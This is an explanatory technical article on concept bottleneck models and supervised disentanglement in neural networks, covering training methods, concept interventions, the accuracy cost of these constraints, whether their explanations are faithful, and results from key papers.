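# Concept bottleneck models and supervised disentanglement: how they work, what accuracy they cost, and whether their explanations are faithful

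## What does it mean to tie part of a neural network to a named concept?

Concept bottleneck models and supervised disentanglement are two families of methods for training neural networks whose inner workings people can inspect. Both start from a list of concepts, properties that people can name and label in the data, such as "bone spur" for a knee x-ray or "black wing" for a photograph of a bird. They then train chosen parts of the network to represent those concepts. A radiologist could check whether the network detected a bone spur and, if the value was wrong, correct it and see whether the diagnosis changed. Constraining the network in this way may reduce its accuracy, and researchers still dispute whether the resulting explanations accurately describe how the model works or are only easy to read.

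### Representations and their unnamed dimensions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one using weights adjusted during training. The list a layer produces for an input is a representation of that input, and each number in it is one latent dimension ("latent" because it appears in neither the input nor the output). An image classifier may reduce hundreds of thousands of pixel values to a representation of a few thousand numbers, then use those to compute a score for each possible label.

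Ordinary training attaches no meaning to any one of these numbers. It adjusts the weights to get the final label right, and many different representations do that equally well. If the last layer computes the label scores by multiplying the representation *h* by a weight matrix *W*, then for any invertible matrix *R*, replacing *h* with *Rh* and *W* with *WR*⁻¹ leaves every prediction the same, because *WR*⁻¹*Rh* = *Wh*. But *R* can mix the dimensions, so one that followed wing colour might now follow a blend of wing colour, beak length and background foliage, with no increase in label error. In real networks the axes are not fully interchangeable, because most layers also pass each number separately through a nonlinear function. Single dimensions sometimes correlate with things people recognise, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

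### Searching a finished network, or naming the dimensions in advance

One approach is to search a trained network for the concept without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe for this purpose. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it, records the representation at some layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. The property can be unrelated to the network's own task. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities with language models, gives the example of predicting the number of lines in a piece of code. A probe that predicts well on new examples shows that the representation contains the property in a form that is easy to extract.

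Even when a weighted sum of a network's representation predicts a concept well, the later layers may not use that concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) adds that it is unclear how to alter the representation so that only this concept changes. Without such an edit, it is hard to check whether a concept such as "the joint space is narrow" affected the diagnosis.

To build a concept bottleneck model, researchers choose the named concepts before training. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one dimension per concept, and add a penalty for every mismatch between a dimension and the human label for its concept. The rest of the network must compute the final label from those concept values alone, which is why the layer is called a "bottleneck". People supply concept labels only during training; afterwards the network predicts the concepts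 from the input. Supervised disentanglement applies the same idea to data that vary in several independent ways, such as shape, size and position. It uses labels to give each of these factors its own dimension or group of dimensions in the representation.

Koh and colleagues compared probing with training on two datasets that later papers also use. The first, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the task is to name the species. Crowdworkers who were not birding experts marked the photographs for 312 yes-or-no attributes, and they disagreed over details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, for example, every crow gets the label "black wings". They kept only the attributes that at least ten species share, which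 left the 112 in the usual version of the dataset. The vote removes noise, but it also gives juveniles, half-hidden birds and the less typical sex the labels of the typical member of their species. A network could therefore score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow with no wing in view.

The second dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. It contains 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's score for the severity of the disease. Radiologists also assessed 18 clinical features. Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, leaving ten concepts that describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone) in different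 parts of the knee. OAI is an unusually favourable case for a bottleneck because each x-ray has its own concept labels and radiologists use these same features to assign the grade.

On both datasets the named dimensions matched the human labels better than the probes did. Probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9% of the attributes wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model that always answered "no" would also have a fairly low error rate. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed attributes and false alarms, is harder to inflate this way, and it was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models. On the x-rays the root-mean-square error, measured in standard deviations of the concept, was 0.68 for the best probe and 0.53 for the bottleneck model. The probe therefore left nearly half of the variation in the clinical features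 unexplained, and the bottleneck model somewhat more than a quarter. The comparison favored the bottleneck models, since they adjusted their own weights to fit the concept labels, while a probe can only add up a network's existing activations. Even so, anyone who knows beforehand which concepts matter has a good reason to train for them.

### Attribute-based recognition before 2020

The idea predates the term "concept bottleneck model". *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on organising the concepts in a bottleneck, traces the idea to "attribute-based" methods in computer vision and to two papers from 2009.

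*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The system extracted low-level features, such as colours and edge directions, from each photograph. From these, 65 separate classifiers scored attributes like "bangs", "eyeglasses" and "round jaw". A final classifier then made the decision using only the two lists of scores and six measures of pose and image quality. The attribute classifiers varied in accuracy, with 95% for smiling and 64% for wavy hair. Each needed at least 1,000 labelled examples, and online workers supplied more than 125,000 confirmed labels in a month for less than $5,000. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark with 6,000 test pairs, the attributes alone gave an accuracy of 83.62%, higher than any earlier method.

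Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, put attributes to a different use, recognising animals of which the system had seen no pictures at all. They took an existing table that scores 50 kinds of animal on 85 attributes and gathered over 30,000 matching images. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015), in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, explain the method with a zebra, whose row in such a table has a one under "has stripes" and a zero under "has paws". One classifier per attribute inspects the image, and the system then picks the class whose row fits best. As a formula, it chooses the class *c* that maximises

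∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ),

where aₘᶜ is the value in the table for attribute *m* and class *c*, the numerator is the probability of that value given the image *x*, and the denominator is how common the value is among the training classes. Adding a new animal takes one new row and no retraining.

The method multiplies the attribute probabilities, which assumes that the attributes are independent, and they generally are not. Akata and colleagues also objected that the attribute classifiers are trained separately from the final task, so the system may predict attributes very well and still choose the wrong animal. Their own method used the same table but was trained directly to rank the correct class above the others, and it did better. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017), a large comparison of methods, included the 2009 methods mainly for historical reasons.

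The shift away from named attributes was sharper in face recognition. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, trained a nine-layer network on pixel values, without attributes, and reached 97.35% on the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues had used. They argued that learned features have an advantage over engineered ones because training can fit them to the task. Their network also learned from four million face images, so the accuracy gap reflects much more than the use of named attributes. Still, Koh and colleagues recount that after end-to-end networks (those that train from raw input to final label as one piece) outperformed the early systems, many came to believe in a trade-off between concepts and accuracy. Bottlenecks remained in use mostly where examples were scarce. *CHOQOLATE* also attributes their decline to the need to label the concepts of every sample, which is fair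 for the face system but less so for the animal one, whose table required only one row per class.

### Complete and incomplete concept sets

Kumar and colleagues had already noted another limit, that many visual cues to a person's identity "cannot be described – at least not concisely". They added "simile" classifiers, which score how closely someone's mouth or nose resembles that of a particular reference person, and accuracy rose from 83.62% to 85.29%. The 65 attributes, at least as their classifiers predicted them, had therefore left out useful information.

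Mutual information quantifies what a set of concepts leaves out. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. The result of an unseen fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If a friend who is always right reports the result, the uncertainty falls to zero, so the mutual information between the result and the report is one bit. If the friend reports on an unrelated coin instead, the mutual information is zero. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. In symbols, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) = −Σ p log₂ p is the uncertainty about A and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known.

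Suppose a photograph shows two fair coins, a penny and a dime, and the task is to count the heads. If the only concept is "the penny shows heads", the concept set is incomplete, because knowing that concept's value leaves one bit of uncertainty about the count, which the photograph would resolve. Adding "the dime shows heads" makes the set complete, because the photograph then provides no further information about the count. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states the general condition as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X provides almost no further information about the label Y. Completeness therefore depends on the data and the chosen concepts, not on the network trained on them.

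A complete set of concepts is also rare. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that labels are expensive and that nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. For example, a list without "scales" is poorly suited to identifying reptiles. Even the OAI study assessed most of its clinical features only in patients who had a grade of 2 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in setting those features to zero for everyone else. The concepts therefore cannot separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so they merged the two grades. A model that sees only an incomplete set of concepts must lose some accuracy, unless it can use the missing information in some other way to predict the label.

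### Meaning and use

Suppose a model outputs the explanation "bone spur: yes, therefore severe arthritis". That explanation is faithful only if the value labelled "bone spur" tracks bone spurs and the prediction depends on that value in the way the explanation states. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study models that fit a concept layer on top of a frozen network. They replace the learned concepts with random weighted sums of the network's representation. These "concepts" mean nothing, yet the models can still reach competitive accuracy. In the simplest case, the representations vary along only *m* independent directions, so *m* or more random sums are enough to recover them, much as *m* independent equations determine *m* unknowns. The label predictor can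 then make the same predictions as the original network. Its output depends on the concept values, so it passes the test of use, but any names given to those values would be false.

The opposite failure occurs in a network that predicts the concepts and the label separately from a shared representation. Its concept predictions may be excellent, but Koh and colleagues note that changing one of them has no effect on the label, because the network doesn't compute the label from them. Even if such a network correctly predicted both a bone spur and severe arthritis, those outputs would not show that it predicted severe arthritis because of the bone spur.

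Researchers usually check whether part of a network represents its named concept by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data. They check whether the model uses the concept by intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept value with a chosen one and letting the model recompute its label. Concept accuracy can be high for bad reasons if the test images share the coincidences of the training images, as with the crow whose wing is out of sight. Intervention shows how the model responds to a change in a concept, which may differ from how a patient would respond. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model may properly lower its grade when someone changes "swelling" to "no", but reducing the swelling in an actual knee would not change the arthritis.

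Papers in this field use "faithful" to mean different things. The common informal definition, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) quotes before proposing its own, is that an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper's own definition ties faithfulness to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance for error, and allows only the kinds of intervention that training has prepared the model for. Schmalwasser and colleagues define a faithful concept layer as one whose outputs match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's data, which tests only meaning. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) instead tests whether a simple stand-in model built from the explanation reproduces the original model's outputs, regardless of what the concepts are named. The random concepts would fail Schmalwasser and colleagues'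 definition but could pass the stand-in test, since their values and weights are enough to recompute every prediction exactly.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistically strict, and called for degrees of faithfulness instead. A graded standard suits concept models better, since one dimension may track its concept closely while another barely tracks its own. But a faithfulness score depends on the test used, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

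## How does a concept bottleneck model work?

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as an x-ray, and outputs one value for each of *k* concepts. A predictor, *f*, takes those *k* values and outputs the label, so the prediction is ŷ = *f*(*g*(*x*)). Researchers can test *g* by measuring concept accuracy and *f* by intervening on a concept.

Most of the computation happens in *g*. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues took ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and continued training its last 12 convolutional layers on the x-rays. Their *f* was a small network of three layers. For the birds, *g* was another pretrained network, Inception-v3, and *f* was a single linear layer, in which each species' score is a weighted sum of the 112 concept values. With 200 species that makes 22,400 weights, and anyone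 can look up how much "black wings" counts towards "crow". The step from pixels to concepts, *g*, can't be read this way, so the explanation covers only the step from concepts to label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls this "selective interpretability" and finds that linear layers are by far the most popular choice for *f*.

### Three ways to train the two parts

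Each training example consists of an input *x*, its concept labels *c* and its final label *y*. The loss function L_C measures the error on a concept, and L_Y measures the error on the final label. Koh and colleagues used squared error for the x-rays, where the concepts and final labels are numerical grades. They used cross-entropy for the birds, which is −log *p* when the model gives probability *p* to the right answer. Only about one bird attribute in ten is present in a typical photograph, so they gave the "yes" labels extra weight in the concept loss.

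Independent training fits the two parts separately. The encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the predictor learns from the human concept labels themselves:

minimise over *g*: Σ L_C(*g*(*x*), *c*), and minimise over *f*: Σ L_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*).

Sequential training fits *g* in the same way and then freezes it. The predictor now learns from the encoder's outputs, mistakes included:

minimise over *f*: Σ L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).

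If *g* is poor at recognising sclerosis, for example, *f* can learn to give sclerosis less weight. Independent training prevents this, because *f* trains only on correct concept values.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

minimise over *f* and *g*: Σ [L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ L_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)],

where *j* runs over the concepts. Here the label error also adjusts the encoder, so the concept values can move away from the human labels wherever that helps to predict *y*.

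The weight λ sets how much label accuracy is traded for concept accuracy. As λ approaches 0, the concept penalty disappears and the model becomes a black box with one narrow layer, whose *k* numbers need not match any concept. As λ grows without limit, no gain in label accuracy can offset a concept error, so the concept labels alone determine *g* and only *f* is fit to the label, which is sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. A value that suits one task may not suit another. With λ = 0.01, the x-ray model's concept values matched the concept labels so badly that replacing them with the true ones slightly increased the error.

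### What the predictor receives

For a yes-or-no concept, *g* computes a logit ℓ, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2.2 becomes about 0.9, and a logit of −1.4 becomes about 0.2. Researchers can pass *f* a soft value, which is either the logit or the probability, or a hard value, which is 1 if the probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

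Hard values discard the encoder's confidence, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that models with hard inputs initially make more label errors than models with soft ones, but that the gap closes as someone corrects the concepts. They also tried a compromise that draws five random sets of zeros and ones according to the predicted probabilities and averages the five predictions. The drawback of soft values is that they can also carry information unrelated to the concept.

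Suppose a model has to choose between two species, A and B, from two concepts. For one photograph, *g* gives "black wings" a probability of 0.9 and "hooked beak" a probability of 0.2. The linear predictor has the weights (2, −1) for species A and (−1, 2) for species B. The scores are then

A: 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6

B: −1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.5.

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Species A's probability is e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^−0.5), or about 0.89.

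A birder looks at the photograph and sees that the wings are brown and in shadow. She changes "black wings" from 0.9 to 0 and leaves "hooked beak" unchanged. The scores become −0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the probability of A falls to about 0.35, and the answer switches to B. The intervention doesn't require retraining the model or running *g* again.

With hard values, the same correction would have left the two species tied. The initial concept values would have been 1 and 0, giving A a probability of about 0.95. After the correction, both values would be 0, so both species would score 0. The soft version switches to B only because of the remaining 0.2 for "hooked beak".

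### Setting a concept to its true value

Probabilities and hard values are easy to correct, because 0 and 1 have an obvious meaning. The x-ray concepts are also easy to correct, because a radiologist's grade can directly replace the predicted one. Koh and colleagues found that replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error of the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model was the most accurate, though it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its *f* had been trained on human labels, the same kind of input it receives after a full intervention.

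Logits are harder to correct because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so someone has to choose the values that stand for "no" and "yes". For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues chose them from the logits that *g* produced for each concept over the training data. They set a concept's logit to the 5th percentile to correct it to "no" and to the 95th to correct it to "yes". These values are extreme but still within the range on which *f* was trained.

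The rule works worst for rare concepts. Some attributes in the bird dataset belong to only ten of the 200 species, so about 5% of the photographs show them. Even if *g* ranks the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile then falls near the border between birds with the attribute and those without it, and a correction to "yes" may produce a value that only weakly indicates the attribute. Koh and colleagues called the procedure ad hoc. When they connected *f* to the probabilities instead, interventions on the joint model worked better, but its error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid makes training harder.

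Users of newer models still have to choose how large an edit to make. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an intervention that adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept labelled as present, then rescales the scores. An offset of 0.5 gave the best balance between correcting wrong predictions and preserving right ones, and raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 81.74% to 87.06%. It corrected 41% of the wrong predictions but made 2.7% of the right ones wrong, even though every edited concept really was present.

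Many of the 112 bird concepts are alternatives, such as "red wing" and "black wing", so Koh and colleagues corrected them in groups, assuming that a person asked about wing colour would name the colour and so settle the whole group. As in most such experiments, the corrections came from the dataset's labels rather than from a person. This makes interventions on the bird data look more effective than they are, because the majority-vote labels describe a typical member of the correct species, whatever the individual bird looks like. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the classification error to 0% on the birds but left it at about 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin images with concept labels from experts. Their tests on artificial data suggest that such a gap can arise when concepts are missing from the list or when concept values vary within a class. When they hid half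 of the relevant concepts, about 13% of predictions were still wrong after every available correction.

### Why the label has to depend on the concepts

Interventions work because the concept values are *f*'s only input. A multi-task network predicts the concepts and the label separately from a shared representation *h*, so overwriting its output for "bone spur" does not change the predicted label.

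Editing *h* instead is ambiguous, because many different edits would change the concept output to "no", and they can have opposite effects on the label. Suppose *h* has two dimensions, the bone-spur score is *h*₁, and the score for severe arthritis is *h*₁ + 3*h*₂. Lowering *h*₁ by 1 lowers the arthritis score by 1. Lowering *h*₁ by 1 and raising *h*₂ by 1 has the same effect on the bone-spur score but raises the arthritis score by 2. Training doesn't determine which of these edits represents the same knee without the bone spur.

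Some models give the label predictor *f* both the concept values and a side channel of unlabelled dimensions. Editing a concept in such a model affects the predicted label, but Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may also carry evidence about that concept, so the edit cannot isolate the concept's contribution.

Even in a strict bottleneck, an intervention only shows how the model's prediction depends on a concept value, not what would happen if someone treated the patient. Knab and colleagues list three requirements for a causal reading. The causal structure must be known, and observational data alone rarely reveal it. The concept set must include anything that influences both a concept and the label, which is a stricter requirement than completeness. The model must also represent how concepts affect each other, and most models do not. If someone sets "joint space narrowing"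 to zero in an ordinary bottleneck model, the bone-spur values don't change, and *f* may receive a combination that doesn't occur in real knees.

### Choosing which concept to correct

Interventions save work only if a few corrections are enough, because an expert who had to check all 112 concepts could simply identify the bird instead. The number of corrections needed depends heavily on their order. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues measured on separate data how much correcting each concept alone improved accuracy, then used a fixed order that started with the most useful concept. For the birds, they picked groups of concepts at random.

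A fixed order takes no account of the image at hand. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a policy that scores every unchecked concept afresh for each image:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the current label once the concept's true value is known. Cost depends on who has to be asked. For chest x-rays, it was 1 for a finding that is very easy to label and 10 for a very difficult one. The expert supplies the value of the highest-scoring concept, the model recomputes its label, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. In one bird photograph, the fixed order began with plainly visible features, such as bill shape. The adaptive policy instead selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and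 the shape of the folded wings.

Such policies can still miss a concept that the model predicts confidently but wrongly. In the example of species A and B, "hooked beak" at 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while "black wings" at 0.9 has only 0.47. Correcting "hooked beak" is also expected to change the probability of A more, by about 0.06 against 0.03. Under either measure, the birder would check the beak first, although the error is in the wings. Shin and colleagues compared several policies with an ideal one that always corrects the largest concept error first. The ideal policy did exceptionally well on all their datasets, but it cannot be used in practice because it requires the true concept values in advance.

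Correcting the most uncertain concepts first nevertheless works well on average. On the birds, Shin and colleagues needed 43 random corrections to halve the label error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain concepts. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Ten random corrections raised their bird model's accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8%, while ten corrections in order of uncertainty raised it to 87.0%. When they randomly flipped 20% of the concept labels in the training data, the starting accuracy fell to 50.3%, and ten corrections in order of uncertainty raised it to 82.0%. With 40% of the labels flipped, even correcting every concept gave only 53.1%, because corrections fix the inputs to *f* but not what *f* has learned from bad labels.

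Other rules use the structure of the predictor. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that ranking concepts by potential gain, which combines the model's weights with its current concept predictions, fixed wrong answers with fewer corrections than ranking them by fixed importance. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a set of shallow decision trees to imitate *f* using hard concept values. For each image, the expert checks the combinations of up to three concepts whose contribution to the trees' output differs most between the possible labels. On the bird photographs, the tree version started at 75.9% accuracy, against 79.8% for the original linear predictor, but overtook it after three such checks. Part of the gain may come from the change to hard values, which removes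 the need for percentiles, but the trees' ranking also beat a linear ranking when both were used to correct the same linear predictor.

Selection can also help when no expert is available. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) chooses which of the model's own concept predictions a diagnosis should rest on. At each step it picks the concept expected to separate the most cases with different diagnoses, and it leaves a concept undecided if the prediction is too uncertain. At the end it drops any concept the diagnosis does not need. Across five medical image datasets, the share of correct diagnoses that relied on at least one wrong concept fell from 27.1% with the strongest earlier method to 9.6%. The explanations were also shorter, averaging 2.0 concepts instead of 4.7, which leaves fewer opportunities for error. Shorter explanations do not account for all of the improvement,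 because on images of blood cells the method was still more reliable than the other methods when all of them used the same number of concepts.

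## How does supervised disentanglement fix the meaning of latent variables, and what does it cost?

Supervised disentanglement usually starts from a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (Jacobsen and Duraisamy, 2021) illustrates the aim with a set of computer-drawn teapots. Each picture has many pixels, but five independent numbers, called the factors of variation, determine them all. Three set the colour and two set the viewing angle. In a disentangled code, each dimension would track one of these factors. If the code were entangled, changing one dimension might make the teapot redder and also turn it.

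### The variational autoencoder

Most of this research uses the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an input *x* into a code *z*, and its decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*. The encoder does not output a single fixed code. For each latent dimension *j* it outputs a mean *m*ⱼ and a standard deviation *s*ⱼ, and during training the network draws *z*ⱼ at random from the normal distribution with those values. The training loss has two parts:

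reconstruction error + KL(q(*z*|*x*) ‖ p(*z*)).

Here q(*z*|*x*) is the distribution that the encoder outputs for *x*, and p(*z*) is the prior, a fixed distribution that the researcher chooses in advance, usually an independent standard normal for each dimension. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second. With a standard normal prior it equals

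½ Σⱼ (*m*ⱼ² + *s*ⱼ² − 1 − ln *s*ⱼ²).

A dimension with *m* = 0 and *s* = 1 for every input adds nothing to this penalty, but it is random noise that gives the decoder no information about the input. A dimension with *m* = 2 and *s* = 0.1 gives the decoder a precise number and adds about 3.8. Jacobsen and Duraisamy show that the average penalty equals the mutual information between input and code, plus a term for how far the overall distribution of codes is from the prior. Training therefore balances accurate reconstruction against keeping little information in the code.

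A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1. A larger β often improves disentanglement, but less information reaches the decoder, so the reconstructions get worse. This is the most direct drawback of disentanglement, and it occurs even when no one has named the dimensions.

### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the axes

Suppose a program draws squares that vary in size, *z*₁, and horizontal position, *z*₂, and that both are independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many squares forms a round cloud with no preferred axes. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

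*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

The new variables are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation and then draws the square would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. But increasing *u*₁ makes the square larger and also moves it to the right, so the new code is entangled. Nobody could tell from the pictures alone which code the program had used.

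*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of this. For any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave their distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method that uses only unlabelled data cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, the factors need not be Gaussian. If they are uniform, for example, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate them together, and convert back.

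The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, but a particular network may still favour the right axes on particular data. A standard VAE favours particular axes because its encoder adds noise to each dimension independently. If the code records size precisely and position only roughly, rotating it would correlate the noise in the two dimensions, which the encoder cannot represent. Jacobsen and Duraisamy credit this independent noise for much of the disentanglement that VAEs achieve without labels.

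This preference proved unreliable in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE variants, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The best known dataset, dSprites, consists of simple white figures on a black background that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in how disentangled the models were. Variant and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, so a model with poor settings could turn out more disentangled than one with good settings just because of its seed.

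They also found no way to identify, without labels, the runs that happened to disentangle well. Reconstruction error and similar measures did not consistently correlate with disentanglement. Settings chosen on one dataset transferred poorly to others. When both the dataset and the measure of disentanglement changed, the chosen settings matched or beat a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

### How researchers score disentanglement

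Locatello and colleagues used six scores, all of which require the true values of the factors. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the easiest to interpret. For each factor, it takes the amount of information that the most informative latent dimension shares with the factor, subtracts the amount shared by the second most informative, and divides by the factor's total uncertainty. If a factor has one bit of uncertainty, and the best dimension carries 0.8 bits about it and the next best carries 0.1, the gap is 0.7. If two dimensions carry 0.4 bits each, the gap is 0, even though the code may contain a lot of information about the factor.

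DCI Disentanglement instead trains a predictor of the factors and checks whether each latent dimension is important for predicting only one of them. The SAP score resembles the MIG but compares how accurately the two best dimensions predict a factor. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores hold one factor fixed while the others vary and test whether a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the codes. Modularity measures whether each dimension shares information with at most one factor.

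All the scores except Modularity tended to rank models similarly, though how closely they agreed varied between datasets. A dimension can score highly and still be hard to read. For example, it could depend on size alone but rise and fall several times as the object grows. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) therefore proposed a stricter standard called alignment, which requires each named dimension to depend on only one factor and to always rise or always fall as that factor increases.

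### What a hundred labels can do

Even a few labels can rule out the rotated code. If someone records the size and position of some of the squares, a dimension that mixes the two will match neither record. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) tested how few labels are enough, using four datasets with either 100 or 1,000 images labelled in each and the rest unlabelled. On dSprites, 100 images are about 0.01% of the total.

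Their method adds a supervised term to the usual loss:

reconstruction error + KL penalty + β*R*ᵤ + γ*R*ₛ.

*R*ᵤ is whatever extra penalty the chosen VAE variant uses to encourage disentanglement without labels. *R*ₛ applies only to the labelled images:

*R*ₛ = −Σᵢ [*z*ᵢ log σ(*r*ᵢ(*x*)) + (1 − *z*ᵢ) log(1 − σ(*r*ᵢ(*x*)))],

where *z*ᵢ is the true value of factor *i*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the encoder's mean for dimension *i*, and σ is the sigmoid function. This is the cross-entropy that concept bottleneck models use for yes-or-no concepts, applied here to graded values. It is smallest when σ(*r*ᵢ(*x*)) equals *z*ᵢ, so it ties the first dimension to the first factor, the second to the second, and so on. Any spare dimensions remain free. A squared-error version of the term worked significantly worse.

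A researcher could also train many models without labels and use the same labelled images only to pick the most disentangled one. With 100 labelled images, the MIG and DCI scores ranked the models much as tests on 10,000 images did. The SAP score was less reliable because it requires training a classifier for each factor, and one factor in a dataset of car images takes 183 values, more than the number of labelled images.

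Locatello and colleagues trained over 52,000 models to compare the two uses of labels. For each approach, they selected models from groups of 36. When they trained on labels, they used 90% of the labels for the supervised term and 10% to choose the best run. Each trial compared the selected models on a randomly chosen dataset and disentanglement score. With 100 accurate labels, training on them did better in 70.5% of trials.

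Locatello and colleagues then degraded the labels to imitate hurried human work. Training on the labels still won 64.8% of trials when they rounded every factor to at most five values, and 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. Neither change harmed either approach much. When the labels covered only two factors, the approaches tied at 50.0% with 100 labels, but training on the labels won 62.6% of trials with 1,000. This fits the rotation argument, since labels for two factors do not stop the unlabelled ones from mixing with each other. They advised labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

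An encoder trained only on the labelled images, without a decoder, did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images. The unlabelled images help the network learn what varies in the data, and the labels determine which dimension represents which factor. But the result depends on favourable conditions, since the datasets are mostly synthetic and their factors are all listed and vary independently.

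### GlanceNets: a classifier on top of a disentangled code

Marconato and colleagues combined a VAE with a concept bottleneck in a model called GlanceNet, which divides its code into named and unnamed dimensions. The decoder rebuilds the input from both, but the classifier computes the label from a weighted sum of the named dimensions only. The unnamed dimensions can therefore hold whatever the decoder needs, such as the background of a portrait, without influencing the predicted label. The loss includes the same supervised term as in the few-label study.

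Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottleneck models on dSprites, pictures of objects held by a robotic arm, and photographs of celebrities. They varied the share of training images with concept labels from 1% to 100%, which gave 15 comparisons. Accuracy was comparable in 14 of them, and the GlanceNets were better aligned with the concepts in 13. When all the celebrity photographs had concept labels, the GlanceNets' alignment advantage was almost 8 percentage points. When only 1% of them did, neither model matched the concepts well.

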